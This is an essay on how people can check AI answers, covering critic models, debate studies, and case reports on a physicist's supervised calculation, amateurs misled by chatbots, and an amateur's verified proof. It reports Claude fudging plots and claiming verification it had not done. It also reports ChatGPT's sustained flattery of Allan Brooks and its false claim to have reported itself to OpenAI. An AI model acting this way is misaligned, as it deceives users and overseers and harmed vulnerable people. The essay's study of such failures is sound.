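A model whose verdicts are unreliable could still help a person judge an answer by pointing out a possible flaw or arguing for the other side. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first approach on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained models to critique code and found that these critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist. There was still a risk that a critic would report a nonexistent bug and persuade a reviewer to mark down good code.

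Ratings from three other models seemed to help physicians in Pakistan, but the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. This made the models' task easier, because they had no particular tendency to make the same errors. The ratings might help less with ChatGPT's natural errors, which other models are more likely to share.

Debate gives a person two opposing arguments instead of one verdict. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they weren't allowed to read. Two models with access to the story each argued for a different answer and quoted from the text, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who read no debate.

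In an earlier experiment with a similar task, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found no benefit. They had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers who saw the arguments did no better, although passages that people had selected from the text did help. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the number of rounds, but the passages may matter most. When a quotation is confirmed to come from the text, the judge only has to check whether it supports the argument, instead of relying on how persuasive the argument sounds.

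*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) moved from stories to disputed facts. People judged claims about COVID-19 after either reading a debate between two AI advisers or talking to a single adviser that argued for one side. Accuracy was about ten points higher with the debate. People whose views were already close to the scientific mainstream gained the most, about 15 points, while sceptics, who were the most likely to hold false beliefs, gained about five.

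A single adviser can easily mislead because nothing in the conversation opposes it. Lay people who read GPT-4V's explanations of skin photographs became less accurate when it defended a wrong diagnosis, and most chatbot users also hear from only one adviser. They could ask a second model to argue against the answer, but they would then have to choose between two arguments, and a good argument against a true claim can make them reject it.

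In the debate experiments, the researchers also knew the right answer and assigned a debater to defend it, so the judge always had it as one of two options. A user can't guarantee that. When a historian asks two models who drew up a charter, both may name the wrong person, and the correlated errors in the multiple-choice tests suggest that they will often name the same one. If the historian then asked one model to argue the other side, the debate would be between a wrong answer and whatever alternative that model came up with.

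The judges in Khan and colleagues' study also lacked only access to the text, and they could understand a quotation from it as soon as they saw it. A lay reader can read every line of a number theory paper and still not know whether a step follows, so two models that quote the paper accurately but disagree about what it proves may not help that reader.

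## Case reports: a physicist who could check and amateurs who could not

In most of the experiments, people spent a few minutes on each question and had little at stake. The people in the case reports worked with a model for weeks and risked their reputations, savings or health on its answers. The reports record in detail what each person knew when accepting or doubting an answer. They can't show how common such cases are, because physicists tend to write up projects that worked, and journalists and lawyers look for ones that ended badly.

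### A calculation the physicist could have done alone

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who works on quantum field theory, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation. He described the project in a March 2026 essay on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit Claude's files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0.

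When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists summarise its shape in a single number, the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur. When these predictions are plotted, the curve has a kink at one value, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations give meaningless results. Physicists fix this with resummation, which adds up the troublesome part of every term in the approximation instead of stopping after the first few.

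Schwartz chose this problem as he would choose a first project for a second-year graduate student. The methods existed, and he was confident that he could do the calculation himself. He reasoned that if a model failed on a problem where he could check every step, it would certainly fail on more open ones. He first asked each leading model to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed.

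He then had three models draft a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks and kept notes on each in a separate file. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft soon looked professional, with equations that seemed right and plots that matched what Schwartz expected.

### What was wrong with the draft

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match, without finding the errors behind the mismatch. He had asked for a plot with a band showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude dropped one kind as too large and then altered the curve to make it smoother, and the result looked as such a plot should.

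Asking Claude to verify its work helped only a little. It often reported that it had verified something when it had not. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with the ordinary approximation, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. It also tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he had to keep asking until it found no more, and even then the draft had a serious error.

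The error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude corrected the formula after he told it to derive a new function for the jets of particles from first principles.

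Claude also could not identify which tests to apply to its results, so Schwartz supplied the standard ones. One, renormalisation group invariance, checks that the prediction does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale introduced for the calculation. Another, the fixed-order limit, checks that the new formula, when expanded, reproduces the first terms of the ordinary approximation. Each test exposed errors in the equations or the code. Once Schwartz had named a test, Claude could carry it out in about five minutes, while a student new to it might take two weeks.

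Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and he treated agreement among all three as a good sign. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms, as one would expect from tests of correlated errors. For example, none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result. Someone who couldn't do the calculation would have had no reason to look further once the models agreed.

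### Two weeks instead of a year

The paper appeared on 5 January 2026, after more than 110 drafts. It contains a new factorisation theorem, and Schwartz reports that other physicists are using it and have begun a project to compare its predictions with experimental data.

Schwartz compares the two weeks with "the usual year" in his summary. He later estimates that the work would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months working alone. The second estimate is the fairer comparison, since a year with a student also trains the student. By that estimate, Claude made him about six to eleven times as fast.

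In nanoscale's *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), the physicist Douglas Natelson calls Schwartz "not exactly unbiased" and notes that Schwartz's essay, published on the developer's site, recommends buying a subscription. One of Natelson's colleagues found AI tools much less effective on little-explored problems. An anonymous commenter asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. It's a fair question, and Schwartz says that models fail on most of the ambitious problems he now tries with them. His account of Claude's errors is easier to believe than his estimate of the time saved, because neither he nor Anthropic gains much by exaggerating the errors.

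Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and need less supervision. In autumn 2026, 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field*, a post by a former particle physicist, described how Anthropic had used its Claude Science system to solve an open problem in the writer's old field for about $1,000. Anthropic paid the writer for an article about the work. The calculation followed a known recipe and was particularly easy to verify, so it doesn't show how well a newer model would do when the user has to find a wrong formula.

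### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, had not finished high school and could not check advanced mathematics. In May 2025, he came to believe that he had made a historic discovery, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). His conversation with ChatGPT lasted 19 days and ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Fortune, 2025).

After watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are finding when they find more digits. He then remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and after 36 messages it was comparing him with the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

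The resulting theory, "chronoarithmics", held that numbers change over time. ChatGPT suggested applying it to the knapsack problem, which asks how to pack the most valuable load within a limit. It guided Brooks through setting up code he did not understand. Within days it claimed they had also broken modern encryption, and it urged him to warn government agencies.

Brooks had doubts from the first conversation and raised them repeatedly. When he asked if he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he hadn't graduated from high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education. On 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only in their conversation. That was close to the truth, but ChatGPT denied it. When his brother thought he was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT wrote a long message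 arguing that he wasn't.

Brooks also looked for opinions elsewhere. Four old friends were enthusiastic. Cryptographers and security agencies mostly didn't reply, though one expert sent him some puzzles to crack and then stopped responding. He asked Google's Gemini about his theory, and it answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable, but didn't address whether it was.

On 24 May, Brooks tried Gemini again in a new chat. He had realised his earlier prompts were leading, so this time he described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real near zero and said that the other chatbot was probably mirroring his excitement and had not run the tests it described. For half an hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT said that the discovery was false.

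ChatGPT then wrote that it had reported itself to people at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the transcript and found that ChatGPT had no way to do this, which OpenAI confirmed. Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on more than 200 messages from the conversation. They classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% as flattering him as unique.

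Praise this common says very little about a theory. Suppose a chatbot praises every correct theory and nine in ten wrong ones. Its praise then multiplies the odds that a theory is correct by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A theory that had one chance in 10,000 of being right would now have about one in 9,000. (These numbers are invented, since Adler measured one conversation and not a sample of theories.)

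Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, told Michigan Public (2026) that the experience left him with suicidal thoughts, and he is now in therapy. He is suing OpenAI, which called his experience "heartbreaking". Brooks was using GPT-4o, and OpenAI designed its successor, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic.

### Other users who believed they had made discoveries

Brooks now works for a support group for people with similar experiences. Another member, Joe Alary, believed he was on the way to a grand unified theory of physics and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He learned otherwise when programmers he had hired looked at his work and found only meaningless fragments of code, each overwriting the last. Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder, proposed a theory of the Big Bang that ChatGPT called visionary, and he realized it was nonsense only after his wife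 left him.

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, according to The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). When he questioned its approval, it encouraged him. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) reports that ChatGPT called his theory one of the most robust systems ever proposed. Irwin, too, is suing OpenAI. His lawsuit blames ChatGPT for delusions and manic episodes that put him in hospital for more than 60 days, according to *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025). The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyer also represents Brooks, describes Irwin as a cybersecurity professional, so he was used to technical work. These accounts come largely from Irwin's side of the case.

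None of the three men (Brooks, Alary and Millar) stopped believing because he had found a mistake in the mathematics or physics. Another man, who thought he had to rescue his chatbot, recognised his own situation when he read a newspaper article about Brooks.

The support group had more than 200 members in January 2026. That number can't be turned into a rate, because many affected people will never have heard of the group, some members joined on behalf of relatives, and nobody knows how many people discuss their theories with a chatbot and come to no harm.

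### Manuscripts sent to physicists

In *I Have a Theory Too* (August 2025), the physicist Wolfram reported that he often received several theories in a single day from people who believed they had made a discovery. Some were written "in collaboration with" an AI. Most relied on high-school physics at best. Some were plainly wrong, but many were too vague or tangled for him to say much about.

People sent such theories long before chatbots existed. In 1975, when Stephen Wolfram was 15 and had just begun writing physics papers, a stranger sent him a theory that electrons and protons are tiny loops of wire carrying current. He wrote back to point out errors and received a flood of handwritten calculations. A chatbot can now make this kind of idea look like a scientific paper. Wolfram thought such a paper almost certainly wouldn't make sense, and he recommended exploring simple computational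 rules instead, using software his company sells.

The same month, 4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics* argued that amateurs who did physics with chatbots had divided the work the wrong way round, supplying the intuition themselves and leaving the checking to the model, which was bad at it. One reader, who had spent six months working this way with ChatGPT and Grok 3, replied that the models called every idea brilliant and that the praise was addictive. The reader knew the praise was unreliable but still could not tell whether the ideas were any good, and asked for a physicist to help develop some "promising" ones.

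In 2026, after the article for Anthropic appeared, readers began sending 4gravitons their own claimed AI-assisted breakthroughs. The writer answered that choosing the wrong person to contact is a bad sign. Only a few specialists can judge a new result in theoretical physics, and anyone who reads the papers in that area will know their names. Amateurs can check whether they know whom to contact, but this tests their knowledge of the field rather than the result.

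Physicists can't safely leave a model to sort these manuscripts either. Superposer's *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes an AI-assisted physics paper that Gemini 3.0 called a breakthrough until the writer pointed out earlier work. GPT-5.1 recognised that the paper contributed nothing new, but none of the models noticed that the paper's criteria did not apply to the theories it discussed.

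Peer review doesn't always settle doubts about an outsider's work. When a composer published a paper on general relativity, readers of Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) argued over whether he should have to defend it in person. One suggested that he present it to physicists and answer their questions. An academic in a similar field replied that nobody had time for that and many scientists couldn't defend their own papers this way. The academic added that the composer's paper had already passed peer review.

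### An amateur's proof that held up

Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, had a very different outcome in April 2026. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open problem one Monday afternoon without knowing its history. A single prompt produced what looked to him like a correct solution.

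A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The problem concerns the sum of 1/(n log n) over every number n in such a set. In 1966, Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is at least x, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Before Price's prompt, the best proven upper limit was about 1.399.

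In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) turned the model's idea into a general method. One version of the argument starts at 1 and repeatedly multiplies by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime, so each number in the sequence divides the next. If the probabilities are chosen suitably, the chance that the sequence includes any given large number n is very close to 1/(n log n). The sequence can include at most one member of a primitive set, because otherwise one member would divide another. The members' probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, which gives the conjectured limit.

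Price could not have confirmed the proof alone. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge who had worked with him on other Erdős problems. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved the earlier limit, said that the model's raw proof was poorly written and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened it.

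Barreto also had the proof certified in Lean with software from the company Math Inc., according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The Erdős Problems website now lists the problem as proved and verified in Lean.

In the What's new post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Tao writes that AI made finding and verifying the proof extremely fast. It still took experts to work out how the proof fitted with earlier research and what else it could prove. Price is one of the paper's eight authors.

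Price and Barreto routinely ask ChatGPT to find errors in its own solutions and try again until it responds that the proof looks correct. On its own, this is close to Brooks asking ChatGPT for reassurance, although asking it to find errors is better than asking for an opinion. Price and Barreto had also been trying Erdős problems since late 2025, so one success doesn't show how often the method works. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI can produce convincing work with mistakes that take a long time to find, and that journal editors have horror stories about such submissions.

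### The evidence each person had

When the model answered, Price knew little more than Brooks did about whether the answer was right. The table compares the evidence four people had while they were still working with their models.

| Person | Evidence at the time that the answer was wrong | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Suspicious terms, plots that looked too good, failed standard tests | His own checking |
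| Brooks | Experts' silence, his brother's alarm, his own doubts | A neutrally worded question to Gemini |
| Alary | His therapist's concern that he sounded manic | Programmers who examined his files |
| Price | None, and the answer was right | Barreto, specialists and Lean |

Schwartz's evidence was about the calculation itself, so he knew where to look. The lack of replies to Brooks was much weaker evidence, because busy experts ignore most letters from strangers, perhaps including a few that are right. Brooks's brother was right to worry, but he was judging Brooks's state of mind, not the theory.

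Brooks did have one strong test of whether chronoarithmics could break encryption. He could have tried to decrypt a message whose contents he didn't know, and anyone could have seen whether he succeeded. Goldman thought novices could judge experts by visible results of this kind. The post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* similarly advises stating a specific, quantitative prediction and running an experiment that would expose it if it were false. The cryptographer's puzzles could have served as a test, but Brooks couldn't read the code and relied on ChatGPT to tell him whether it worked.

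Both chatbots also tended to agree with the user. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. This did less harm in his case because he could tell when an answer was unjustified and object to a particular step. When he told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong, it had something specific to recalculate. Brooks couldn't identify a step that looked wrong, so he kept asking whether he was crazy.
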